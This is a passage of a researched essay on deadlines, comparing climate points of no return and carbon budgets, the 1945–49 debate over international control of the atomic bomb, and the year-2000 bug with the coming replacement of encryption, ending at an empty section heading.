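At the present rate of emissions, the remaining carbon budget would last three years. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) estimates the latest year in which serious cuts can begin, which is more useful for a government to know. The researchers built a fast statistical model that imitates a collection of large climate models, including the differences between their results, and used it to simulate thousands of possible futures for each plan for cutting emissions.

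The plans are simple. Until the chosen year, underlying emissions grow by 1 per cent a year. From then on the renewable share of energy, which was 14 per cent in 2015, rises by a fixed number of percentage points annually. The point of no return is the last starting year that still keeps warming in 2100 below the limit with a given probability. For 2°C they found:

| Yearly rise in renewable share | Accepted risk of exceeding 2°C | Large-scale carbon removal | Last year to start |
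|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33% | No | 2035 |
| 5 points | 33% | No | 2045 |
| 2 points | 5% | No | 2022 |
| 2 points | 33% | Yes | 2042 |

Every row of the table assumes the same climate, so the 23-year range in dates comes from how much risk people will accept and how fast they think they can build. Going from 14 to 100 per cent takes 43 years at 2 percentage points a year and about 17 years at 5 points, so a faster programme can start later. If governments could stop all emissions overnight, they could delay the decision on 2°C until the 2050s.

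The deadlines for limiting warming to 1.5°C were much earlier. With a one-in-three risk of exceeding that limit and no carbon removal, the slower programme had to start in 2018 and the faster one by about 2027. Defining "pre-industrial" as the eighteenth century, when the world was slightly cooler, brought the 1.5°C deadline forward by five or six years.

These years are not predictions to rely on today. Aengenheyster and colleagues thought their values might be a little optimistic, partly because they ignored temporary overshoots before 2100. On the other hand, CSIRO reports that carbon dioxide emissions have grown by only 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, less than the 1 per cent the model assumed. The years are more useful for showing how the deadline changes with the plan. Anyone who announces that the world has until 2035 has already chosen a temperature limit, an acceptable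 risk of exceeding it and a speed of construction, and should state all three.

### Emissions already on order

Emissions fall slowly partly because of what people have already built. A coal-fired power station may run for 40 years. If it emits 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, it will emit 120 million tonnes over that time. Researchers call the future emissions expected from existing equipment "committed emissions". They are the main measure of carbon lock-in, the tendency of fossil-fuel equipment to keep itself in use.

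Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, estimated that the fossil-fuel equipment existing in 2018 would emit roughly 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of its life if owners kept running it as they had in the past. More than half of this would come from generating electricity. China accounted for about 41 per cent of the total and the United States for 9 per cent. The remaining budget for 1.5°C was then between 420 and 580 billion tonnes, so the world could have stopped building fossil-fuel equipment and still exceeded the limit. Power stations that companies had planned or begun to build would add about 190 billion tonnes.

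Later work looked at fossil fuel supply. In *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, Trout, Muttitt and colleagues counted the oil and gas fields and coal mines that companies had opened or were developing. They found that burning all the fuel in them would also push warming past 1.5 °C.

"Committed" is a stronger word than the evidence supports, because an owner can close a power station after 20 years instead of 40, which avoids half of its emissions but wastes part of the investment. A government can make this happen by paying for early closure or by making the owners bear the loss. Each new plant adds to the cost of early closure, which is a good reason to decide before construction starts, although money spent on the cleaner alternative is just as hard to recover.

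Early closure would have been the only way to stay within the budget of 2019. It didn't happen on anything like the necessary scale.

### Where 1.5°C stands now

In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a report on exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon* reports that this was the first time UNEP had described staying below the limit as impossible rather than unlikely. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarises UNEP's yearly assessment from October, which found that the chance of meeting the limit with little or no overshoot "has been lost". On the best path the assessment considers, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century, and there is about a 50 per cent chance of getting back to 1.5°C by 2100.

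The point of no return for limiting warming to 1.5°C has arrived before warming has reached that level. Human-caused warming was still 1.37°C in 2025. The World Meteorological Organization estimates a 75 per cent chance that the average for 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C, the Climate Centre reports.

UNEP's best path is also demanding, because greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, compared with 2025. Governments' pledges, if carried out in full, would achieve cuts of 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether they can. Forster and colleagues add that removing a tonne probably undoes the warming from emitting a tonne if the excess is small, but that in some models removal works less well when the excess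 is large.

### Earlier deadlines

Campaigners and scientists had named deadlines before 2018. In 2006 the former US vice president Al Gore said that without drastic measures within ten years the world would reach a point of no return. In 2008 the writer Andrew Simms gave the world 100 months, which ran out in 2016. These warnings are hard to judge because, as usually quoted, they don't specify which outcome people could no longer prevent, or with what probability. By Aengenheyster and colleagues' estimates, the world had already lost a 95 per cent chance of avoiding 1.5°C of warming by 2016, but it was far too early to give up on avoiding 2°C.

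A call from 2017 is easier to check. Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate negotiations, published *Three years to safeguard our climate* with several prominent scientists. They wrote that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". They also listed what the world needed to have done by 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) compared the list with the latest data when the three years were up:

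| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric cars are 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities bring 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Less than 1.5% renovated at all (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| Over $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

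The group had also wanted no approvals for new coal-fired power stations after 2020. In 2019 the world added 68 gigawatts of coal capacity, which Legal Planet equates to about 110 plants. If each emits 3 million tonnes a year for 40 years, the plants added in that one year will emit 13 billion tonnes, about a tenth of the carbon budget left in 2026.

Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, then recovered and reached new highs. Legal Planet treated the episode as a lesson in the harm that deadlines do, but six years later the 2017 call looks better than that. It warned that the goals would slip out of reach if emissions didn't start to fall by 2020. The fall was brief, and the 1.5°C goal is now out of reach. If the warning also covered 2°C, it was too pessimistic, since CSIRO puts the remaining budget for an even chance of 2°C at 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years at present emissions.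 The call also claimed that meeting the targets would keep 1.5°C within reach, which nobody can test.

### The case against climate deadlines

Asayama and colleagues, including the climate-policy researcher Oliver Geden and the geographer Mike Hulme, accept that climate change is serious but object to setting a deadline for it.

People who face a deadline may move it. The countdown to 1.5°C depends on how the limit is defined. A government that counts the carbon budget as exhausted only if the temperature fails to come back down by 2100 gains decades without cutting emissions. It could also delay the deadline with solar geoengineering, which reflects some sunlight away from the Earth. That could stop warming quickly, but the carbon dioxide would remain in the atmosphere. Asayama and colleagues compare it to a loan that people can repay only by removing carbon on a huge scale. If they never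 do, they have to keep reflecting sunlight.

The first part of this was a good prediction. In 2026 UNEP's director said that 1.5°C was still the goal but that the world must now approach it "from above". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "overshoot is not surrender" (The Brussels Times, *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*, 2026). The new goal comes with a list of cuts and a large bill for carbon removal, so it would be unfair to call it only a trick to avoid admitting failure. But it does change the limit, because it allows the world to exceed 1.5°C for many decades.

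The second objection concerns emergency powers. Once governments accept that time is running out, someone can use the emergency to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule. *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) mentions the scientist James Lovelock's call in 2009 to suspend democracy for a war on emissions. But the main example from 2019 is reassuring. The British parliament's declaration of an emergency had no legal force, and the following month parliament adopted a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 in the ordinary way.

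The cry-wolf objection is that if people hear that disaster will come by 2030, and 2031 looks much like 2029, they may stop believing climate scientists. Opponents of climate policy already quote old deadlines to discredit them. The argument is plausible, but neither Asayama and colleagues nor Hayes measures whether missed dates have reduced trust in climate science. The fable is also a poor comparison, because the boy lied, whereas the 2017 group was broadly right about 1.5°C. The group's difficulty was that nothing visible happened when the date passed.

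Probably the strongest objection is that the deadline suggests a cliff edge, when most effects of climate change are gradual or intermittent. A person who believes in the cliff will wrongly conclude after the date that there's no point in trying. *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), from the research institute Climate Analytics, raised the same worry when it criticised UNEP for describing the failure at length and saying little about phasing out fossil fuels.

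Some parts of the climate, such as ice sheets, may have real thresholds, but scientists don't know exactly where they are. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that talk of tipping points conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. There is also no reason to expect a physical threshold at exactly 1.5°C, which diplomats rounded to the nearest half degree.

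### The case for them

One reply is that acting quickly is worthwhile even if 2030 isn't a threshold. According to Mail & Guardian's summary of UNEP's figures, five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate come to about 200 billion tonnes and add about 0.1°C to peak warming. This is consistent with the carbon-budget estimate of 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, which gives 0.09°C. Each year of delay therefore adds about 0.02°C, whether before or after 2030. In PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, the climate scientist Andrew Weaver says that 1.5°C isn't "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage.

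This argument also applies to unknown thresholds, because when people don't know where a sharp threshold lies, the risk of crossing it rises gradually with warming. If an ice sheet could become unstable anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming, with every temperature in that range equally likely, then each extra tenth of a degree adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing it.

That argument supports urgency, but not deadlines. The case for the dates themselves is that they get people to act. Henk Dijkstra, one of Aengenheyster's co-authors, hoped that "having a deadline" would give politicians a sense of urgency, according to Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action*. Even Hayes, who dislikes emergency rhetoric, thinks it deserves some credit for recent political action, "or at least talk of" it. Most voters understand running out of time more easily than tonnes of emissions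 or degrees of warming.

Parliaments and courts can also work with dates. Britain's net-zero law sets a target year. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court drew on a national carbon budget in ruling that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The government then brought its net-zero date forward from 2050 to 2045. A law that merely told ministers to act urgently would have given the judges much less to enforce. Unlike the twelve-year deadline, these dates come with intermediate targets that somebody has to meet while still in office.

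It is unclear how much the deadlines achieved. CSIRO reports that carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year in the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Cheap solar panels and policies that predate 2018 account for some of the slowdown, and no one can observe how emissions would have changed without the headlines. Researchers can, however, run small experiments with and without a known threshold and compare how people behave.

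### Thresholds and dates in the laboratory

The standard experiment comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held €120 at the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, each lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start. An equal share of the target was €20, or €2 a round.

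Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk of losing everything. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent and none when it was 10 per cent.

The failures at a 10 per cent risk of loss are easy to understand, because a student who gives nothing in a group that misses the target keeps €36 on average, more than the €20 left after paying a fair share. At 50 per cent the two amounts are equal. At 90 per cent the student who gives nothing keeps €4 on average, so paying is five times better, provided that the others pay too. Even then half the groups failed, although they knew the threshold, the date and the risk, and could see each other's contributions.

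Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked what happens when people don't know where the threshold is. Each player in a group of ten had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed too few, every player lost €15. Before contributing, the players could propose a group target and announce what they would give, as countries do in negotiations.

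In one version the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and in another they knew only that it was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but cooperation collapsed when it was uncertain. Contributions then averaged less than 100 chips, too few to avoid the loss wherever the threshold was. The players also pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged.

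The incentives explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone is giving 15 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but causes a loss of €15, so nobody wants to. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays, the player gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone would be better off if every player gave one. When the threshold is known, the players only have to coordinate, which people are much better at than acting against their own interest.

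Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm. When the threshold was known to be 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, groups cooperated about as well as when they knew both exactly. Holding back a chip still guaranteed a loss, and the average loss was still €15.

The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, a player near the top of the range gains by giving the last expensive chip when

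15/w + 0.05 > 1

which means that w must be less than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges of different widths in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, and found that behaviour did differ sharply on the two sides of such a dividing line. Groups with a narrow range often avoided the disaster, and groups with a wide one almost never did. So halving the uncertainty about a threshold may achieve nothing if the remaining range is still too wide.

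In these games the players are unsure how much they have to do, but they know when the game ends. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) made the end uncertain. They kept groups of six, a known target and a 90 per cent risk. Some groups knew they had ten rounds. For others the game lasted ten rounds on average but could stop after the eighth round, or after the sixth in the most uncertain version.

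An uncertain date was less destructive than an uncertain threshold. Players who couldn't be sure of having later rounds gave more in the early ones and responded more to what others had just given. But contributions became more unequal, and the largest uncertainty appeared to reduce the number of groups that succeeded. The result doesn't support the view that people need a date before they will act, or the view that an unknown date motivates them without doing any harm.

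These experiments are good evidence about incentives but much weaker evidence about governments. The experimenters assigned the versions of the game and changed one thing at a time, so the difference in results between a known and an unknown threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's game is very unlikely to be an accident. But the players were mostly students who stood to lose a few tens of euros within an hour or so, and they had equal wealth, equal responsibility for the problem and the same loss to face. Much of the damage from climate change will fall on people who are poor or not yet born, and the ministers who make the promises will mostly have left office. Governments also have options the students lacked, such as imposing tariffs on a country that contributes nothing, or inventing a cheaper chip.

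The students in the games cooperated because the threshold was real and they trusted the experimenter who told them about it. Climate scientists could not recreate those conditions by announcing one firm threshold and leaving out the error bars. The threshold for an ice sheet would still be uncertain, and a government that read the original research would find the range. Even people who believed the announced figure would stop believing it once the world passed it and nothing visible happened.

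## International control of the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Nobody could dispute that this deadline had passed, and diplomats had not chosen it, as they chose the 1.5°C warming limit. But in the four years before the test, well-informed Americans' predictions of when it would happen ranged from 1947 to never. During those years, the United States had to decide whether to seek international control of the bomb before a second country had one.

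### Why control had to come first

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the heads of American war research, argued for international control of the atomic bomb in September 1944, ten months before Hiroshima. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. Bush feared that trying to keep the bomb secret would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts and end in a catastrophic war. They proposed that countries exchange all scientific information under an international organisation, which could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. The proposal went to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but nobody forwarded it to President Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

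In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb, considered how the United States might stay safe on its own in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Monopolising the world's uranium would fail too, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and would very probably find some. A bigger arsenal wouldn't prevent a surprise attack and might even tempt a weaker enemy to try one. The remaining options were a treaty or moving people and industry out of the big cities.

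The Franck Report expected the arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb, so the United States could influence when it started. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The report favored demonstrating the bomb to the world's representatives in a desert or on a barren island, arguing that few countries would trust a nation that had dropped it on Japan without warning. If a treaty looked unlikely, however, even a demonstration might be a mistake, since other countries would be more reluctant to join the race while they had to guess whether the bomb worked.

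Stimson reached a similar conclusion after Hiroshima, but in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) he wrote that whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered far less than whether it was a willing partner by then. He feared that relations would sour if the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop making bombs and lock away its existing ones if the British and Soviets accepted the same limits. He admitted that this was a gamble and might help the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner.

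Stimson was therefore describing a situation that would worsen gradually, as each month of suspicion made a treaty harder to reach. Patterson supported him in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, drawing on the same forecast. The experts' estimates ranged from four to twenty years, so even the optimists agreed that the American monopoly would end, and he argued that policy should be designed for a world without it.

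In a June 1946 radio discussion, *The United Nations and the Bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946), the chemist Harold Urey argued that countries that had worked on bombs for a while would acquire a vested interest in continuing. An early treaty would have to overcome only one such interest, the American one.

Others thought the American monopoly on the bomb was worth more than a treaty. James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July 1945, hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with. It didn't, and by October he had also lost interest in negotiating about control. According to the Department of Energy, he told colleagues he would urge Truman to procrastinate. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb and that the United States would have a long military and diplomatic advantage in the meantime.

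Advocates of control also faced a practical objection, because they could be right about the deadline and still have no workable plan. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, warned that nobody had yet devised a realistic system of inspection and that a country producing atomic energy for industry would be only a short step from a bomb.

### What the Baruch Plan offered

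In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to find a workable plan for international control. A panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main thinker, drafted one by March. Their plan, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

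The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed relying less on inspection. According to HistoryCentral, the consultants saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that depended on police-like methods alone. If every country ran its own atomic plants, inspectors would have to determine each plant's real purpose. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority control the world's uranium mines and own or run every dangerous plant. A national government that built such a plant would then be breaking the rules whatever its intentions, and other countries would have time to respond before it had a bomb.

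The United States would have to share its knowledge with this authority and would lose its lead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described sharing as only hastening this loss, because the monopoly would "inevitably disappear". The loss looked larger to people who expected the monopoly to last longer.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch (1946), *The Baruch Plan*, opens with a choice "between the quick and the dead". The plan kept the international authority and added punishments for offences including possessing a bomb illegally, separating bomb material, seizing the authority's property and obstructing its work. Baruch argued for acting quickly against violators, saying that "to delay may be to die". No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself from punishment.

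The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge of how to make them only after the control system was agreed and working, with its punishments settled.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would first sign a treaty that banned making, keeping and using atomic weapons. Within three months of the treaty taking effect, they would destroy all existing weapons, which only the United States had. They would work out the methods of control afterwards, and the veto would stay.

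Each side proposed a plan under which the other would take the first serious risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its uranium while the Americans still had bombs, and to trust them to disarm later. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviets were secretly building some. The voting rules in Baruch's plan were another obstacle. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July, and Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) stresses that the authority would have taken decisions by a majority, which the United States could count on. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet support, and the talks petered out in 1948.

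Perhaps no offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. It seems more likely than not that in 1946 Stalin was determined to have the bomb whatever anyone offered, in which case the opportunity that the advisers were so anxious to use had never existed. It is harder to be sure about Bush and Conant's proposal, because the Americans made no offer until twenty months later, after they had bombed two cities.

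### How long the Americans thought they had

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected the forecasts that Americans made during the monopoly. To see what they implied, suppose that a control system would have taken three years to set up once governments had agreed on it. The consultants themselves spoke only of "a period of years". The latest date for an agreement is then three years before the expected bomb:

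| Forecast | Made in | Soviet bomb expected | Latest date for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49 | 1945–46 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 1948 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 1957–62 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 1948 |
| US intelligence, most probable date | July 1949 | Mid-1953 | Mid-1950 |
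| What happened | | August 1949 | August 1946 |

On this assumption, the real deadline for agreement came eleven weeks after Baruch's speech. Szilard's estimate would have allowed two more years of talks, and Groves's would have allowed leaving the matter to the president after next. The intelligence estimate of July 1949 implied that the first Soviet test was a year away, when it was eight weeks away.

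Groves had given two other estimates that autumn, seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace in September 1945 and five to twenty years in October. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Truman is supposed to have thought that the Soviets would never build a bomb. Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed two years in December 1945, which was too pessimistic, but by the following April he had moved to five.

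Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to expect the first Soviet bomb later, and their forecasts were less accurate. Groves knew, as most forecasters didn't, that the Americans and British had bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also knew how hard it was to build the factories. He was right that uranium and industry would slow the Soviets most. But he based his forecast on what the Soviet economy could do in normal circumstances, and Stalin could force a poor country to put the bomb before everything else.

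The intelligence analysts made a similar mistake with uranium. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes their projections as becoming "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they thought one doubtful before 1953, and from July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible.

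In January 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside atomic work, and the quantity was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Intelligence analysts dismissed the report because prewar surveys indicated that the Soviets lacked the uranium ore, but the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals. Franck and colleagues, who had no informants, had avoided this error in 1945 by considering the country's size.

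The estimate of July 1949 shows that a deliberately cautious forecast can still predict too late a date. A State Department official explained in a covering note that military planners wanted to be safe, so the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. But the analysts had proof only of a programme to make heavy water, one of two materials that can moderate a reactor, and that route would have taken until at least mid-1951. They had heard "not even low grade rumors" of the other material, pure graphite, although the Soviets had been running a graphite reactor for a year.

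Espionage also saved the Soviets a year or two, according to William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it and close to the British forecast of January 1951. These were good estimates for a country that had to work everything out for itself.

Even the accurate forecasts were vague about what they predicted and when the count began. Franck and colleagues' "three or four years" fits very well if counted from Hiroshima, since the first Soviet test came four years and three weeks later. Bush and Conant gave the same number in September 1944, and if they were counting from then, the four years ended about a year before the test. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. A forecaster might mean that the Soviets would understand the bomb, test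 one, or have enough to attack the United States. Many people settled on five years for different reasons, which made the number look more solid than it was. Some who said five years in 1945 were still saying five years in 1949.

Gordin sees the same difficulties in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can. Companies rather than armies now hold the secrets, and forecasters don't agree on what would count as general intelligence. He thinks the atomic forecasters had an easier job, because they were watching one country try to build something that Americans had already built.

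Waiting for a Soviet test before responding also required a way to detect one. The United States set up a system of aircraft with filters for radioactive dust, but it was not running routinely until the spring of 1949. It had raised 111 false alarms, from earthquakes and other natural causes, before a plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of the Soviet explosion on 3 September. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but the test came ten months before the earliest predicted date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

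### The argument for striking first

In 1946 Urey listed three possible responses to the bomb: do nothing, attack at once while no other country had one, or agree on control. He favoured control, but the argument for attacking had almost the same premises: that the American monopoly was temporary, that a war with bombs on both sides would be a catastrophe, and that the chance to prevent it would soon be gone.

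From 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that only an international authority with a monopoly of force could prevent an atomic war. Since the Soviet Union was unlikely to join one willingly, he wanted the West to press it to join, and to threaten war if it refused, while the West alone had the bomb. He expected the Soviets to give way but accepted that the West might have to carry out the threat. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview, when he was leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament.

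Some officials held similar views. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned him. By then the original deadline had passed, and its supporters had replaced it with the date when the Soviets would have enough bombs to do serious damage.

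A country that expects to become weaker has a reason to fight now, even if both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. Today the stronger country has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 80 to it. In five years its chance will be only 50 per cent. The rival could then expect 40 from a war and would refuse any settlement that gave it less, so the stronger country could get at most 60 by waiting, compared with 80 by attacking now.

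Yet war today is worth nothing to the rival, which has a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 and a certain cost of 10. It would gladly promise to accept 15 forever and leave the stronger country with 85. Both would be better off than if they fought. The trouble is that in five years the rival will be strong enough to demand more, and nobody can hold it to the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In this simple model, the stronger country attacks when

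(p₁ − p₂)V > c₁ + c₂

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning now and later, V is the value of what they dispute, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war to the two sides. If war cost each side 30 instead of 10, the same decline in strength would no longer be a reason to attack. An international authority that both sides trusted could also remove the reason, by making the promise enforceable. This is what Baruch's punishments were for, and it is why the argument for control and the argument for war were so close together.

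A simple calculation can make a preventive attack on the Soviet Union look justified, but only by assuming that the attack would end the danger for good. If a later atomic war would kill 500 million people and an immediate war would kill 50 million, then on that assumption attacking saves lives on average whenever the chance of the later war is above 10 per cent. But the United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have marched into western Europe in reply. Unless the Americans then occupied the world's largest country, the Soviets could have rebuilt, with a much stronger reason to use the bomb. The 50 million deaths would have been certain and permanent, whereas the later war has not happened in more than 75 years. That is partly luck, but the people who wanted to attack had treated the war as close to inevitable.

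Talk of attacking the Soviets also gave them a reason to hurry and to hide their work. Gordin notes that it suited them to hint in 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret, to deter an attack. He adds that it also suited them to say nothing after the real test, when they still had no stockpile. Stimson had predicted in 1945 that such pressure would speed up their programme.

### What governments recovered later

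Burr links the Soviet test, which ended the American monopoly, to the American decision to rearm on a huge scale in 1950 and to Stalin's greater confidence in approving North Korea's invasion of the South. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. No government has come close to reviving the plan for an international authority that would own the dangerous plants.

International control was still possible after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Countries without the bomb promised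 not to acquire it and to accept the agency's inspections. In return they got access to peaceful technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s. By the mid-2020s nine countries had it. South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on American protection. Even so, this is a much better outcome than Urey expected if governments failed to agree on control in 1946.

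The advisers were wrong to treat the Soviet bomb as the end of the opportunity, because it made some kinds of agreement easier. Once the Soviet Union had its own weapons, it shared the American interest in keeping them from other countries, and the two governments drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Neither had to disarm first, and each could keep its Security Council veto, which had been one of the main obstacles to agreement in 1946.

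The later system depends on inspecting plants that governments own, which is the weakness the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants warned about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency's inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The limits on testing are also incomplete, because the 1963 ban allowed underground tests and the complete ban that governments signed in 1996 has still not come into force.

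The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967. Abolishing nuclear weapons by treaty would now require persuading nine countries to give up their bombs, rather than the one that had them in 1946. Each of the nine has laboratories, armed forces and alliances built around its weapons, the vested interest that Urey described.

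## The year 2000 bug and the replacement of today's encryption

Programmers in the 1990s knew that a large share of the world's software would start to go wrong at midnight on 31 December 1999, whereas Americans in the 1940s had to guess when the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb. The people who look after encryption also have to guess. They expect that a large quantum computer will one day break the methods that have long protected internet traffic, but they don't know when. In December 2026 they learned that AI had found weaknesses in some of those methods before a quantum computer could break them.

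### Two missing digits

Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, and later programmers kept the habit. This did no harm while every year began with 19. In 1999, a pension program could calculate the age of somebody born in 1930 as 99 − 30 = 69. A year later, it would get 00 − 30 = −30. Other programs would sort invoices from 2000 ahead of those from 1999, and some would fail to treat 2000 as a leap year.

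Programs that processed future dates could fail before 1 January 2000, so they had to be fixed sooner than other software. In Britain, thousands of shops' card machines stopped working on 28 December 1999 because they checked dates several days in advance.

The repair was slow because programmers had to find every date in millions of lines of old code, change it and test the result. The thorough method was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits and had the program read 00 to 19, say, as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the deadline, and a few programs failed in January 2020.

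The consultancy Gartner forecast that the work would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion.

### Was the repair necessary?

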